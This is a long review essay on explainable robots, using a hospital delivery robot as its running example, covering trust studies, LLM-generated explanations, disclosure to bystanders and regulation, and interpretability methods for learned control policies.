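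The accuracy result is encouraging because participants had to judge the plan rather than answer a survey about their attitudes. But the reported accuracy covers people who had asked for an explanation, and no comparison group judged the same routes without one, so it is hard to tell how much the explanations helped. The experiment also couldn't show whether participants would have caught a bad plan, or how one would have affected their growing trust, because every route could be carried out.

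The study also measured how much worse a robot's plans become when it avoids explanations by choosing the route its user expects. On these maps, the robot's best plans had an average plan cost of 5.5 and needed an explanation of 2.5 changes. Plans that needed no explanation had a plan cost of 16. In a hospital, this would mean sending the robot down corridor A because the nurse expects it, then having it turn back when it reaches the bed.

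### Predicting the robot and liking it

A nurse who understands a robot should be able to predict what it will do next time. According to Gebellí and Lemaignan (2025), of PAL Robotics, researchers who study people and robots commonly assume that users build a mental model of the robot, which helps them predict its decisions. But researchers often measure something other than prediction. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) draws on Kim and colleagues' review of 73 papers on explainable AI, and stresses that trust, understanding, usefulness and performance are related outcomes but not interchangeable.

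Trust has received the most attention. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots* (Sobrín-Hidalgo, Guerrero-Higueras and Matellán-Olivera, 2024), a systematic review of how robots produce explanations, also starts from trust. Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies of AI systems in general to re-examine the belief that more explainability automatically brings more trust, and note that earlier experiments had given mixed results.

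Results for robots are mixed as well. In *Trust Through Transparency* (2025), 30 students and faculty members watched a mobile robot with and without explanations from a vision-language model. They rated their trust 16.7% higher and their understanding 23.3% higher with explanations. They gave these ratings in a survey after watching, and did not have to predict where the robot would go. The reported overall preference of 76.7% also doesn't match the study's own formula, which gives 83.3% for the printed counts (22 in favour and 6 neutral out of 30).

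By contrast, Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid (2025), in *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot*, found no significant effect of a robot's explanations on trust. People trusted the robot more when they had more control in disagreements with it about how to do a task. A nurse might prefer a button labelled "wait for corridor A" to even the best explanation of why the robot didn't wait.

Other experiments suggest why trust is a poor measure of understanding. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.949 between participants' trust in a robot and their satisfaction with its explanations. The two questionnaires therefore share about 90% of their variance (0.949²), and may well have measured the same general impression.

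A robot's warmth seems to explain part of the link between useful explanations and trust. *A Multi-Modal Explainability Approach for Human-Aware Robots in Multi-Party Conversation* (2024) examined how people's trust in a robot's competence related to how useful they found its explanations. The total effect was 0.31, of which about 0.10 ran through how warm the robot seemed. An analysis of survey answers cannot prove which came first, but a manufacturer could apparently raise trust scores somewhat by giving its robot a friendlier voice.

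Explanations can increase users' trust in a system without making them feel that they can predict it better. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested software that searches for good settings by trial, with no robot involved. Total trust scores rose significantly with all three explanation formats, but the subscale for understanding and predictability was one of two that did not follow this pattern.

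Trust can also depend on a robot's nonverbal behaviour. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) separately varied whether the robot explained itself, how readable its intentions were from its movements, and how predictable it was. All three significantly affected people's trust in the robot's performance and their acceptance of it. Many studies vary such factors together. *REX* (2024) found more trust in robots that repaired a failure and explained it than in robots that did nothing, but that comparison cannot separate the effect of the explanation from that of the repair.

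Explanations may also change whom people blame. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, discusses a 2006 experiment by Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds on robots that behaved unexpectedly. Explanations influenced people's views more when the robot was more autonomous, and in that case people blamed others less. On a ward, an explanation might keep a nurse from blaming the pharmacy or the porter for a late delivery. But the nurse may still be unable to predict what the robot will do next.

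*HiBRIDGE* (2026) describes a better test for a robot that joins group conversations. Participants watched clips that stopped just before the robot spoke. In one task, they saw an explanation with the decision masked, to test whether it helped them infer what the robot would do and whom it would address. In another, they predicted the decision with no explanation in front of them, to test whether they had learned how the robot usually behaves. The second task is more demanding because an explanation shown just before the guess can reveal the answer.

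The same design would work at the hospital junction. Researchers could show nurses a new case in which the detector reports a bed with confidence 0.45, a level at which the two developers' robots take different corridors, and ask which corridor their own robot will take. A nurse who has learned the relevant rule can answer correctly, but one who has only heard "there was a bed in the way" has to guess, even if she likes the robot.

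A live display might teach such rules by letting people watch decisions as they happen. Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson, at the University of Bath, developed ABOD3, a program that draws a robot's plan as a graph whose elements blink when the robot's software calls them. They expected less technical users to find the display easy to follow, and they wanted developers to be able to trace an element back to the sensor reading that triggered it. They knew of no study comparing visual with spoken presentation.

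Showing people more of the robot's workings does not reliably help. In *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024), participants who saw all of a robot's raw sensor data were no more accurate at locating and explaining its failures than those who saw only video. This result doesn't count directly against ABOD3, because a plan graph with readable labels is much easier to understand than raw data, but it suggests that the labels matter more than the amount of information shown.

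### When a language model writes the explanation

In that experiment, participants who read a narration that a language model had written from the robot's data located and explained failures more accurately than people with the other interfaces, and faster than those with the raw video. The model did poorly when it received raw data from several sensors at once, but better when it summarised each source separately before combining the summaries. The experimenters used one mobile robot in one environment, and the narration was slow to produce. Even so, this is stronger evidence than a trust survey, because participants had to find out what had gone wrong.

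Language models are appealing for explaining a robot's actions because text generated directly from plans and logs is hard to read. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues observe that such text is mostly truthful but verbose. In their system, a program extracts the cost, duration and number of tasks from each of the robot's past plans and stores them using a formal vocabulary. Logical rules then compare the plans, and a language model turns the comparison into a few sentences, which the user can ask it to shorten or clarify.

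They tested it on a laboratory copof an industrial task in which a person and a robot inspect the cases of computer drives. The explanations were shorter and more readable than those of an earlier method, and they scored close to the original in meaning on an automatic measure of similarity. That measure is a weak check on truth, because "corridor A was blocked, so I took B" and "corridor B was blocked, so I took A" use the same words and would probably score as similar, but one of them would send the nurse to look for a bed in the wrong place.

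Fewer papers report error rates than readability scores. *RAIDER* (2025) reports one for a system in which a language model investigates problems with a robot's actions by calling software tools, for example to check whether another object blocks the one the robot has to pick up. The system explained the problem correctly in 88.83% of cases, so about one explanation in nine was wrong or missing. In 47.4% of the failures, the model had omitted a necessary check. In 26.3%, it had the information it needed but reached the wrong conclusion. The rest came from misidentified objects and badly formatted tool calls. These percentages would match a total of only 19 failures (9, 5, 4 and 1), so the breakdown is a rough guide.

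A failure rate of one in nine is probably tolerable for late deliveries but too high for explanations that people will act on. An engineer would naturally worry more about the kind of wrong conclusion than the number. A bad inference from complete data is harder to spot than a missed check, because it leaves no gap in the record and reads like a good one.

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* reports worse results for two language models, which it compared with its own method of deriving reasons directly from the tree. The smaller model almost always included at least one invented reason. Both models sometimes ignored the required format, and both took orders of magnitude longer than the direct method. The method's developers ran the comparison themselves, and newer models may invent less. But a behaviour tree already contains the reasons, so having a language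 model work them out again may be unnecessary.

*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a language model invented far fewer details when it was given a decision path, a chain of conditions that leads to the action. Giving it only the robot's states sometimes led to more invented details than giving it no description of the behaviour at all, apparently because the model was more cautious without one. How often a model invented details did not correlate significantly with how well it predicted the robot's next action, so a hospital couldn't screen for false explanations by checking whether the same model predicts the robot's route correctly.

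It is safer for the delivery robot to take the reason from the planner's records and use the language model only to word it. Another program could then check the sentence against the record and reject it if it named the wrong corridor or turned "0.62" into "certain". Learned policies have no such record of reasons, and a reasoning trace that a policy produces alongside its movements needs separate tests.

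### Too much trust and too much information

The usual aim in this field is calibrated trust, meaning that people rely on a robot where it is reliable and not elsewhere. Theodorou and colleagues give the example of a care robot that malfunctions without its patients noticing. Patients who keep relying on it put their health at risk. An explanation can increase such misplaced trust by sounding competent, as the overconfident users in Kaur and colleagues' experiment show.

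The wording of a robot's explanation can affect whether its user trusts it too much. If the detector is well calibrated, 38 of every 100 corridors it reports as blocked with confidence 0.62 are clear. The threshold robot avoids all 100, and its 38 unnecessary detours add 25 m each, or 950 m of driving in total. A nurse who hears "a bed was blocking corridor A" each time has no reason to suspect that some detours are unnecessary. If she hears "I was 62% sure", she may look down the corridor, see that it is clear, and tell the robot to go ahead.

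Information about why a robot makes errors can help its user. Lyons describes a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people used an unreliable program to spot targets in pictures of woodland. Their trust dropped after the program's mistakes but recovered faster if they knew why it failed. Lyons counts this as better calibration, but it is only better if the program deserves the trust it regains. An experiment on overtrust has to include cases in which the robot is wrong and record whether people overrule it, because average trust could rise whether the explanations informed people or merely reassured them.

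People can miss an important fact in a long explanation as easily as in a short one, which is one argument for keeping explanations minimal. Another option is to let users choose how much they hear. Theodorou and colleagues want people to be able to request accurate information on a robot's goals, progress, sensor inputs and reliability. *Theory of Mind for Explainable Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) cites a study by Kerzel and colleagues in which several levels of explanation improved comprehension, but it also cites work in which robots' explanations did not improve understanding or decisions.

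People differ a good deal in how often they want explanations. In the 2018 search-and-rescue game, participants seemed to fall into two groups, those who kept asking for explanations and those who seldom did. About a third of the time, they paid for an explanation even when the robot's route was already the best one on their own map. Explaining on request serves the first group without annoying the second, provided that people know when to ask. A nurse who sees nothing odd about a late delivery, for example, won't know to ask about it.

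Alternatively, the robot can offer an explanation when it has probably surprised the user. *Improving robot understanding using conversational AI* (2025) proposes that a robot should communicate when the user's understanding of its state differs from its actual state. Model reconciliation gives one way to measure this difference. In the nurse's model, the robot's route is 75 m and the best route is 40 m, so the extra 35 m should surprise her. The hospital could have the robot send a message only when the difference exceeds a limit, perhaps a higher one for linen than for medication. For smaller differences, the nurse could press the "why" button. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues' system uses a cruder test that needs no model of the user. It marks a plan as atypical if its cost, duration or number of tasks falls outside the range of most past plans. This would work for an experienced nurse,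 who knows what is typical, but less well for a new one.

Either trigger depends on the robot's own records. Theodorou and colleagues raise the same objection to the robot in Kim and Hinds's experiment, which explained itself only when it detected that its behaviour was unexpected. They point out that nothing guarantees a robot will detect its own misbehaviour. They add that detecting a fault is often easier than diagnosing it, so a robot can usefully report that something went wrong even if it cannot identify the cause. But if the delivery robot's sensors missed the visitor in corridor B, its records would show only a slightly long trip with no contact. The nurse would get a correct explanation of the detour and no sign that anything else needed explaining.

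## What people near a robot should be told

The visitor in corridor B hasn't asked the hospital robot for anything or read its manual. She doesn't know that it has a "why" function, and she may be within arm's length of it for only three seconds. Høystad (2026) calls people like her "incidentally copresent persons" in *FIT Guidelines*, a design booklet from a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Most people a robot meets in a public space are in her position, although research has mostly dealt with users. Anything the robot discloses to her has to be presented without her asking and be clear at a glance.

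People near a robot would benefit from knowing where it is about to go, what it records, whether a person is driving it remotely, and that it is a machine. Lawmakers have paid the most attention to the last of these, which is probably the one people need least.

### Where it will go next

Høystad recommends borrowing turn indicators and brake lights from road vehicles because visitors already know what they mean. A sound reaches people who are looking at their phones or cannot see, but a hospital ward already has many beeping devices. A projector can mark the strip of floor that the robot will drive over. The strip shows the robot's direction and how much room it needs, and it can appear around a corner before the robot does. A robot can also signal through its movement, for example by moving to the left of a corridor early to show which side it will pass on.

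A longer projected path gives more warning but is more likely to be wrong. At 1 m/s, a 2 m strip gives the visitor two seconds' warning and a 4 m strip gives her four. But the robots in Nav2's campus trial requested a new route once a second, so a similar robot could redraw the longer strip several times before reaching its end. When it does, the visitor may already have stepped out of the old strip and into the new one. If a learned policy returns half a second of movement at a time, the robot can accurately project only the next 50 cm at this speed, unless another program plans further ahead.

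Unlike any kind of explanation, these signals can help even when the robot's perception has failed. If the sensors missed the visitor, the projected strip would have crossed the spot where she stood, and she could have moved. But the signal has to come from the same commands that steer the wheels. A light that follows the planned route while the controller swerves around an obstacle would send her the wrong way.

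Høystad's evidence is encouraging but mostly about feelings. She cites an experiment by Inoue and colleagues in which displaying a delivery robot's status and speed reduced pedestrians' anxiety. In her own survey, 62 participants rated AI-generated images of robots, some of which followed her eight guidelines. Those robots scored significantly higher on acceptance, and the cues made their purpose and ownership clearer. However, status signals were only one of the eight guidelines, so the result can't be credited to them alone, and a still image can't show whether people would step aside in time. The hospital could test this by running the robot down corridor B with the projector on and off on alternate days and counting how often it has to brake for someone.

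More signals would not necessarily help. Høystad warns that flashing lights, scrolling text, constant animation and signals a robot gives when nothing is happening all become noise.

### What it senses and stores

A visitor who sees a robot's camera can't tell whether the images are deleted after a second, stored on the robot for a week or sent to the manufacturer to train the next version of its software. A useful notice would therefore distinguish what the robot senses from what it stores, and state how long it keeps the data and who receives them. A stored video of the visitor outside a cancer ward reveals far more about her than a laser scan of the distance to her shins.

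HRI Value Compass' *Privacy*, which summarises a literature review and focus groups, reports that participants wanted robots to disclose what they can do and what data they share. Participants also thought the setting mattered a lot, and that using a robot at home was completely different from using one in public.

Little of this fits on the side of a robot. The hospital could put a camera symbol, one line about storage, and a code linking to the full details on the robot's body. It could also hang a sign at the entrance to the ward, where people can read it before the robot films them. Høystad also wants the robot to show the operator's name, legible from several angles, and a phone number or another way to reach the operator. Her rule is that if a company has a robot on the street at 11 pm, people must be able to reach the company at 11 pm. After the contact in corridor B, the visitor would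 need that number more than anything else on the notice, because whoever answered could stop the robot from overwriting its recording.

A notice isn't consent, since a visitor who objects to the camera may have no other way to reach the ward. A notice can also reveal too much about other people. Høystad's participants distinguished a robot that shows it is going to a café, which they accepted, from one that shows a home address. This suggests labelling the side of the hospital's robot "pharmacy deliveries" and leaving out room numbers.

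Telling people that they are being monitored interferes with the job of some robots. HRI Value Compass notes that when a child confides in a robot, sharing the information may improve the support the child gets but damage the child's sense that the robot keeps secrets. A child who knows that a classroom robot reports to the teacher may tell it less. That is a loss if the child then goes without help, but hiding the reporting would mean getting the child to confide by letting them believe something false.

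### Whether a person is driving it

Why the robot touched the visitor depends partly on whether it was teleoperated, meaning controlled by a person at a distance. If it was, the decision was the operator's, and the planner's records would be of little use in explaining it. A stranger may also have been watching her through the robot.

1X, a US company, advertises teleoperation as a feature of NEO, a humanoid robot for homes that costs $20,000 or $499 a month. According to the launch announcement, *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), NEO does basic chores by itself, and owners can schedule a "1X Expert" to guide it through chores it doesn't know. The announcement does not mention what the Expert can see, or when.

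SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article about the robot, describes the company's terms in more detail. The Expert is a 1X employee in the United States who wears a virtual-reality headset and sees the home through two wide-angle cameras in NEO's head. According to the article, the Expert can see into the home only during a session that the owner has scheduled and then approved by voice or phone. While the Expert is connected, the light rings on either side of NEO's head change colour. 1X also promises to blur people in the picture and to let owners mark rooms as off limits.

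Statements by 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, complicate the picture. The Jerusalem Post reports him as saying that the company will ask buyers to agree that operators can look into their homes, so that it can collect training data, and that operators will do most of the work at first. But the company's list of questions and answers, which TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes, allows owners to opt out of helping to improve NEO. Both can be true if the opt-out covers the later use of recordings and not the live view, since nobody can steer a robot around a kitchen without seeing the kitchen. A buyer should get that distinction in writing. (A lawyer's commentary on Mondaq puts the operators' share of the work at 30–40%, but gives no source for the figure.)

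Only the owner has these controls. The same commentary points out that a dinner guest has agreed to nothing. She can learn about the operator only from the colour of the ear rings, and only if she knows what it means. Blurring may hide her face, but SMARTmania observes that it does not hide the rest of the home, such as letters on the table. The rings also would not show whether the robot was saving video for training when no operator was connected. A spoken notice at the start of the session that a 1X employee can now see the room would inform her much better. For robots in public places, Høystad suggests a panel that shows whether the robot is driving itself or a person is operating it.

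Hidden teleoperation also misleads people about what a robot can do. At an event in October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots poured drinks and chatted with guests. People controlled part of this remotely, but according to SMARTmania, Elon Musk did not mention it on stage. A guest who thought the robots were acting autonomously might trust the next robot too much. A robot's design can also falsely suggest human oversight, and Høystad advises designers against adding decorative hatches that give this impression.

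### That it is a machine

Though hardly anyone would mistake the delivery robot for a person, some people might mistake a humanoid with a human face and voice for one, especially if they have dementia or poor eyesight. Two recent sets of rules address this risk.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name, to design any system intended to interact directly with people so that those people are clearly told they are dealing with AI, no later than the first interaction. This is not required where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person in the circumstances. The article also requires organisations that use systems for recognising emotions or sorting people by biometric features to inform those exposed to them, with exceptions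 for some police uses.

The exemption may not cover the delivery robot. The article concerns AI, and although the robot is obviously a machine, a visitor could reasonably suppose that a porter was driving it from another room. It is also unclear whether someone who merely passes the robot is interacting with it directly, though she probably is if it says "excuse me". Article 50 does not require anyone to disclose that a person is operating a robot, so under this rule a guest watching NEO fold laundry need not be told that an Expert is controlling it.

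China's plan goes further on identity but is at a much earlier stage. On 2 December 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology published a notice about a proposed mandatory national standard, *Ethical Design Requirements for Humanoid Robots*. According to Global Times (2026), a robot would have to identify itself as a robot for as long as it was switched on. Users would have to confirm intimate physical contact in advance and could switch off a robot's emotional mode with one touch. The standard would also limit emotional companionship and ban robots from encouraging emotional dependence. The Xinhua report *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) also lists privacy requirements, including informed consent, automatic protection in private settings and time limits on stored data. Each robot would carry a unique identification code.

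The ministry is consulting from 3 to 9 December on whether to start work on the standard. None of this is law yet, and the ministry has not published a finished text for comment. N1's *Kina uvodi obavezne etičke standarde za humanoidne robote* (2026) reports that the drafters would have 18 months, so a draft could take until about the middle of 2028. The main drafters would include three makers of humanoids (UBTECH, Unitree and AgiBot), a standards institute and Peking University. N1 also mentions ethical guidelines for robot research that China's science ministry issued two days before the notice. Under these guidelines, developers should not hide that a machine is not human, but the guidelines are not a mandatory product standard.

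A permanent signal has an advantage over a single announcement because people who enter the room later will also notice it. The reported requirements leave its form open, so the drafters will have to choose among options such as a light, a label and a recurring sound. They will also have to address teleoperation. If a humanoid signals "robot" while an employee looks through its cameras, the signal is accurate about the machine but could mislead a guest about who is effectively in the room with her. Separate signals for the robot and the remote operator would avoid this.

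### The cost of saying so

The best-known evidence that such disclosure has a drawback comes from an experiment with software bots. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and told them, truthfully or falsely, which it was. In each round, the two players separately choose to cooperate or defect. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect.

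Participants cooperated more with bots they took for people than with real people. When they knew they faced a bot, they cooperated less and the bots' advantage disappeared. Playing repeated rounds with a cooperative bot did not remove this bias. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, treats the result as part of a recurrent "machine penalty", in which people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial. An earlier review, *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024), reports a similar pattern in groups. A few bots that pass as people and always cooperate can raise cooperation, but groups with identifiable bots did no better than all-human groups.

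The size of the penalty seems to depend on the setting. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), participants saw only anonymous totals for their group, and the group's behaviour predicted their cooperation while the label "AI" or "human" did not. In a prisoner's dilemma in the same experiment, participants most often expected cooperation and cooperated themselves. They did so in nearly half of all cases under both labels, and slightly more often under "AI". The 2026 review also cites experiments in which rewards and punishments reduced the bias against machines.

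Much of the 2019 result does not apply to a robot in a corridor. The players could not see their partners, so a bot could pass as a person, and it lost that advantage when the researchers revealed what it was. The visitor can already see that the delivery robot is a robot, so it has no such advantage to lose by being labeled as one. The finding applies better to a machine that can pass for human, such as a voice on the telephone or, some day, a very lifelike humanoid.

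The underlying bias could still affect robots that everyone recognises as robots. If people give way less readily to a machine than to a porter, deliveries will take longer, and removing a label won't change that. We don't yet know whether they do. *The Emotional Dilemma* (2023) describes conflicting results from prisoner's dilemma games with robots. People have tended to cooperate more with humans than with robots, but in a game with several human and robot players they cooperated more with the robots, possibly because the humans' strategies were harder to predict. In another game, people played more empathetically when the robot's memory would be erased if it lost. Playing for points is also a poor model of stepping aside in a corridor, which takes a visitor only a second or two and prevents a collision.

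The regulator may partly want a drop in cooperation or warmth toward companion robots. China's ministry proposes the permanent signal alongside limits on emotional dependence, so the signal would be working as intended if it made an owner a little less attached to her humanoid by repeatedly reminding her that it is a robot.

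## Looking inside learned control policies

A sign or projected path can be accurate even if nobody knows why the robot chose its route. The nurse's "why" button and the investigator's log must give the reason. If the robot runs on a learned policy, researchers have to reconstruct that reason from the network.

### Why a learned policy has no reason on file

Suppose developers train the delivery robot's policy on recordings of people driving it around the hospital. The training program repeatedly compares the policy's wheel speeds with the driver's and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. Nobody writes a rule for blocked corridors, and several rules may fit the recordings equally well. If a porter stood beside the bed in most recordings, a policy that turns away from porters would score as well in training as one that turns away from beds. The developers might not notice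 until the robot met a bed with no porter beside it.

What the policy learned is also spread through the network. Each layer turns the camera image into long lists of numbers, called activations. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) explain that a person can't name what any one activation stands for, because a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has activations. Each activation mixes parts of many quantities, and each quantity is spread over several activations, which researchers call superposition. An engineer therefore can't find "bed in corridor A" by checking a single activation.

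The decision is also spread over time. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) recorded the training data for their robot arm ten times a second. A delivery robot that set its wheel speeds at that rate while driving at 1 m/s would set them 650 times in corridor B. None of those outputs is "take corridor B". The turn itself might consist of 30 slightly different steering commands over three seconds.

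### Heat maps over the camera image

A saliency map colours each part of an image according to how strongly it affects a network's output. The simplest kind uses the gradient. Take the robot's bed detector, and let *S*(*x*) be its score for "bed" when the pixels have the values *x*. The map is

*E*(*x*) = ∂*S*/∂*x*,

which gives one number for each pixel: how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. For a toy detector with two pixels and the score *S* = 3*x*₁ + 0.1*x*₂, the map is (3, 0.1), so the score is 30 times as sensitive to the first pixel. For a real network, software computes the gradient by working backwards through the layers and then paints the large values over the photograph in bright colours. If the colours cover the bed, the engineer will probably conclude that the detector recognised the bed.

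In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output and working back towards the input. A network with random weights recognises nothing, so its map should look different from the trained network's. In the other test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network can only guess at new images, so a map that explains recognition should change too.

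Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which computes gradients at a late layer and gives a coarser map. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers the researchers randomised, and so did a combination of guided backpropagation and GradCAM. An edge detector, which traces outlines and needs no training, produced very similar pictures.

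With two other methods, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the label, no longer matched the original map. Someone judging by eye could easily have accepted the altered map because it still looked like a bird.

Later work qualified these results. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the task. Guided backpropagation also passed when the images contained several objects and only one determined the label. The paper also points out that nobody knows what the correct map looks like. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied both tests to detectors, the kind of network that reported the bed, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still used randomisation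 to check a new image classifier. The tests are therefore best run on the hospital's own detector. A map that fails there is useless for finding faults in the detector. Passing shows that the map depends on the network, but the map may still mislead the person reading it.

That danger is greater with a policy, because people use a saliency map to explain behaviour over time. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed researchers' use of saliency maps for game-playing programs trained by reinforcement learning. They found 46 claims in 11 papers. Forty of these proposed an explanation of the program's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

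Atrey and colleagues then tested some explanations themselves. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a gap through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. The map was bright at this gap, which suggested that the program had learned to aim at gaps. But when they shifted or mirrored the wall, the bright area did not reliably follow the gap, and seemed to depend on where the gap was on the screen.

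In Amidar, a game like Pac-Man, the saliency map highlighted the displayed score. The researchers altered the display in four ways, for example by resetting it at intervals or counting it down. The program played worse, to different degrees, but the score's brightness on the map hardly changed. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency was between 0.041 and 0.274. The map therefore correctly marked the score display as important, but it couldn't show which alterations would do harm. Moving the game's enemies closer to the player also didn't make them noticeably brighter on the map, although they had seemed brighter at close range to people watching.

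Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game and then rendered a new image from it. Many saliency methods instead blur or grey out part of the existing image. The result is an image the game could never show, and the network may respond to it oddly. In a hospital, the equivalent of changing the game state is to move the bed a metre to the left and photograph the corridor again. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest such experiments, and that seems right for robots too.

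### Copying the policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action. If a small tree behaves like the learned policy, people can read the tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, an algorithm for making trees that copy a policy. The main aim was to prove things about the policy's behaviour, which is very hard to do with a large network.

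VIPER records which action a trained network takes in each state, trains a decision tree on these records, and then lets the tree control the system. The tree's mistakes lead to states that the network would have avoided, so VIPER adds the network's action for each of those states to the data. It repeats this cycle and keeps the tree that performs best. An older algorithm, DAgger, works the same way but treats every disagreement between tree and network as equally bad, so its tree could match the network 99% of the time and still fail in the 1% of states where the choice of action matters most.

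VIPER corrects this by giving each state *s* the weight

*l*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*).

*V*(*s*) is the total future reward if the network acts from state *s* onward. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total if the system takes action *a* before the network takes over, and "min" picks the worst available action. The weight is therefore how much reward the worst possible mistake in that state would lose. Suppose the delivery robot loses one point for each metre it drives and 1,000 for each contact with a person. The values below are invented, except that the junction uses the distances from corridors A and B with a bed 20 m into A.

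| State | Future reward, network's action | Future reward, worst action | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, straight corridor | −30 | −32 | 2 |
| Junction, bed in corridor A | −65 | −105 | 40 |
| Visitor directly ahead | −50 | −1,050 | 1,000 |

VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights. It would pick a recorded junction 20 times as often as a recorded stretch of clear corridor, and a visitor directly ahead 500 times as often. A small tree has room for only a few questions, and this weighting directs most of them to the states where errors are serious. In Bastani and colleagues' analysis, the bound on how much worse the tree performs than the policy it imitates grows in proportion to the length of the task, if the tree is accurate in the critical states. DAgger's bound can grow with the square of the length.

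Decision trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes performed perfectly on the Atari game Pong, a simplified version of Pong, and cart-pole, in which a cart has to keep a pole upright. They were about a tenth the size of DAgger's trees. For the simplified Pong, Bastani and colleagues wrote both the game and the tree as linear inequalities and had a solver search for any starting position from which the tree would lose. It found one, and making the paddle slightly longer fixed the problem. This kind of search can rule out a loss from every starting position, which saliency maps cannot do, however many are produced.

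All three tasks are small, though. The simplified Pong tracks five numbers (the ball's position and velocity, and the paddle's position), and cart-pole tracks four. In the Atari game, the tree received the positions of objects rather than pixels. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, but a robot that starts from a camera image needs another component to extract the positions first.

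The trees are also less readable than their size suggests. A balanced tree of 1,023 nodes has 512 end points, each nine questions from the start. An engineer can follow nine questions to explain one turn, but nobody can keep all 512 paths in mind and predict what the robot will do next. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction, and notes that VIPER works only with a fixed list of actions, so engineers would have to divide a delivery robot's wheel speeds into steps.

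*MAVIPER* (2022) extended VIPER to several agents acting together, a setting closer to that of a hospital with a fleet of robots. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees performed worse than the best possible trees of the same size.

Whether the tree's answer is a faithful explanation depends on which program drives the robot. If the hospital runs the tree, the nine questions caused the turn. If it runs the network and uses the tree only to answer the nurse, the answer describes the tree, and the network may have chosen corridor B for a different reason.

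### Finding and altering internal features

Since 2025, several groups have looked for meaningful features inside vision-language-action models, then altered those features to test whether they affect the robot's movement or merely accompany it.

Häon and colleagues used the fact that these models start out as models of images and text. Part of each layer, the feed-forward part, computes a weighted sum of fixed vectors,

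FFN(*x*) = Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*)*w*ᵢ,

where the input *x* determines the weights *f*ᵢ but the vectors *w*ᵢ stay the same. Each vector raises the probability of certain words in the model's vocabulary. One vector in π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, favours "slow", "slowest" and "calm", among others, even though developers had since trained the model to output only movements. Häon and colleagues picked out groups of such vectors, replaced their weights with a fixed number, and measured the change in movement.

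In simulation, they steered OpenVLA through ten long household tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of tests for robot arms. "Fast" vectors produced movements 27.73% larger on average than "slow" vectors. Depending on the settings, the effect ranged from slightly in the wrong direction (−0.091 standard deviations) to large (1.419).

They also used a version of π0 on a real UR5 arm, which moved a toy penguin into a basket and a toy seal onto a plate. With six "low" vectors turned up, the arm carried the penguin lower than under any other condition in ten runs, but "high" vectors made little difference compared with no intervention. In the speed test, the arm made only its ordinary movements while the researchers recorded what the altered model would have output. "Slow" vectors gave the slowest outputs, and "fast" vectors again made little difference. The results show that some readable features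 influence movement, but they don't explain any particular movement. Häon and colleagues also warn that a "slow" group may mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck".

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, intervened more drastically by recording a model's activations during one task and inserting them when the same model was given a different scene and instruction. They tried this on five vision-language-action models, and their experiments totaled more than 420,000 runs. In π0.5, a successor to π0, the movement resembled the recorded task more than the requested one in 99.6% of cases, excluding near-ties. The figures for SmolVLA and GR00T N1.5 were only 52.1% and 57.0%, so a finding about one model's internals may not apply to another's.

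They repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real UR10e arm. The arm carried out the recorded task instead of the requested one in 26 of 26 runs in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never did so without the insertion, and did so once in 48 runs with random activations of the same strength. When the researchers moved the target object 10–15 cm from its recorded place, the arm still reached for the old place in all 50 runs, closing on air or on whatever block was there.

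Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy replays movements tied to fixed positions and has little understanding of the task. The last experiment is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the inserted activations came from a scene with the object in its old place, and without them the arm went to the object's new place. Grant and colleagues cite better evidence from tests by Zhou and colleagues, in which moving objects slightly reduced success on LIBERO tasks to 0% for OpenVLA and π0, and to 38% at best for π0.5.

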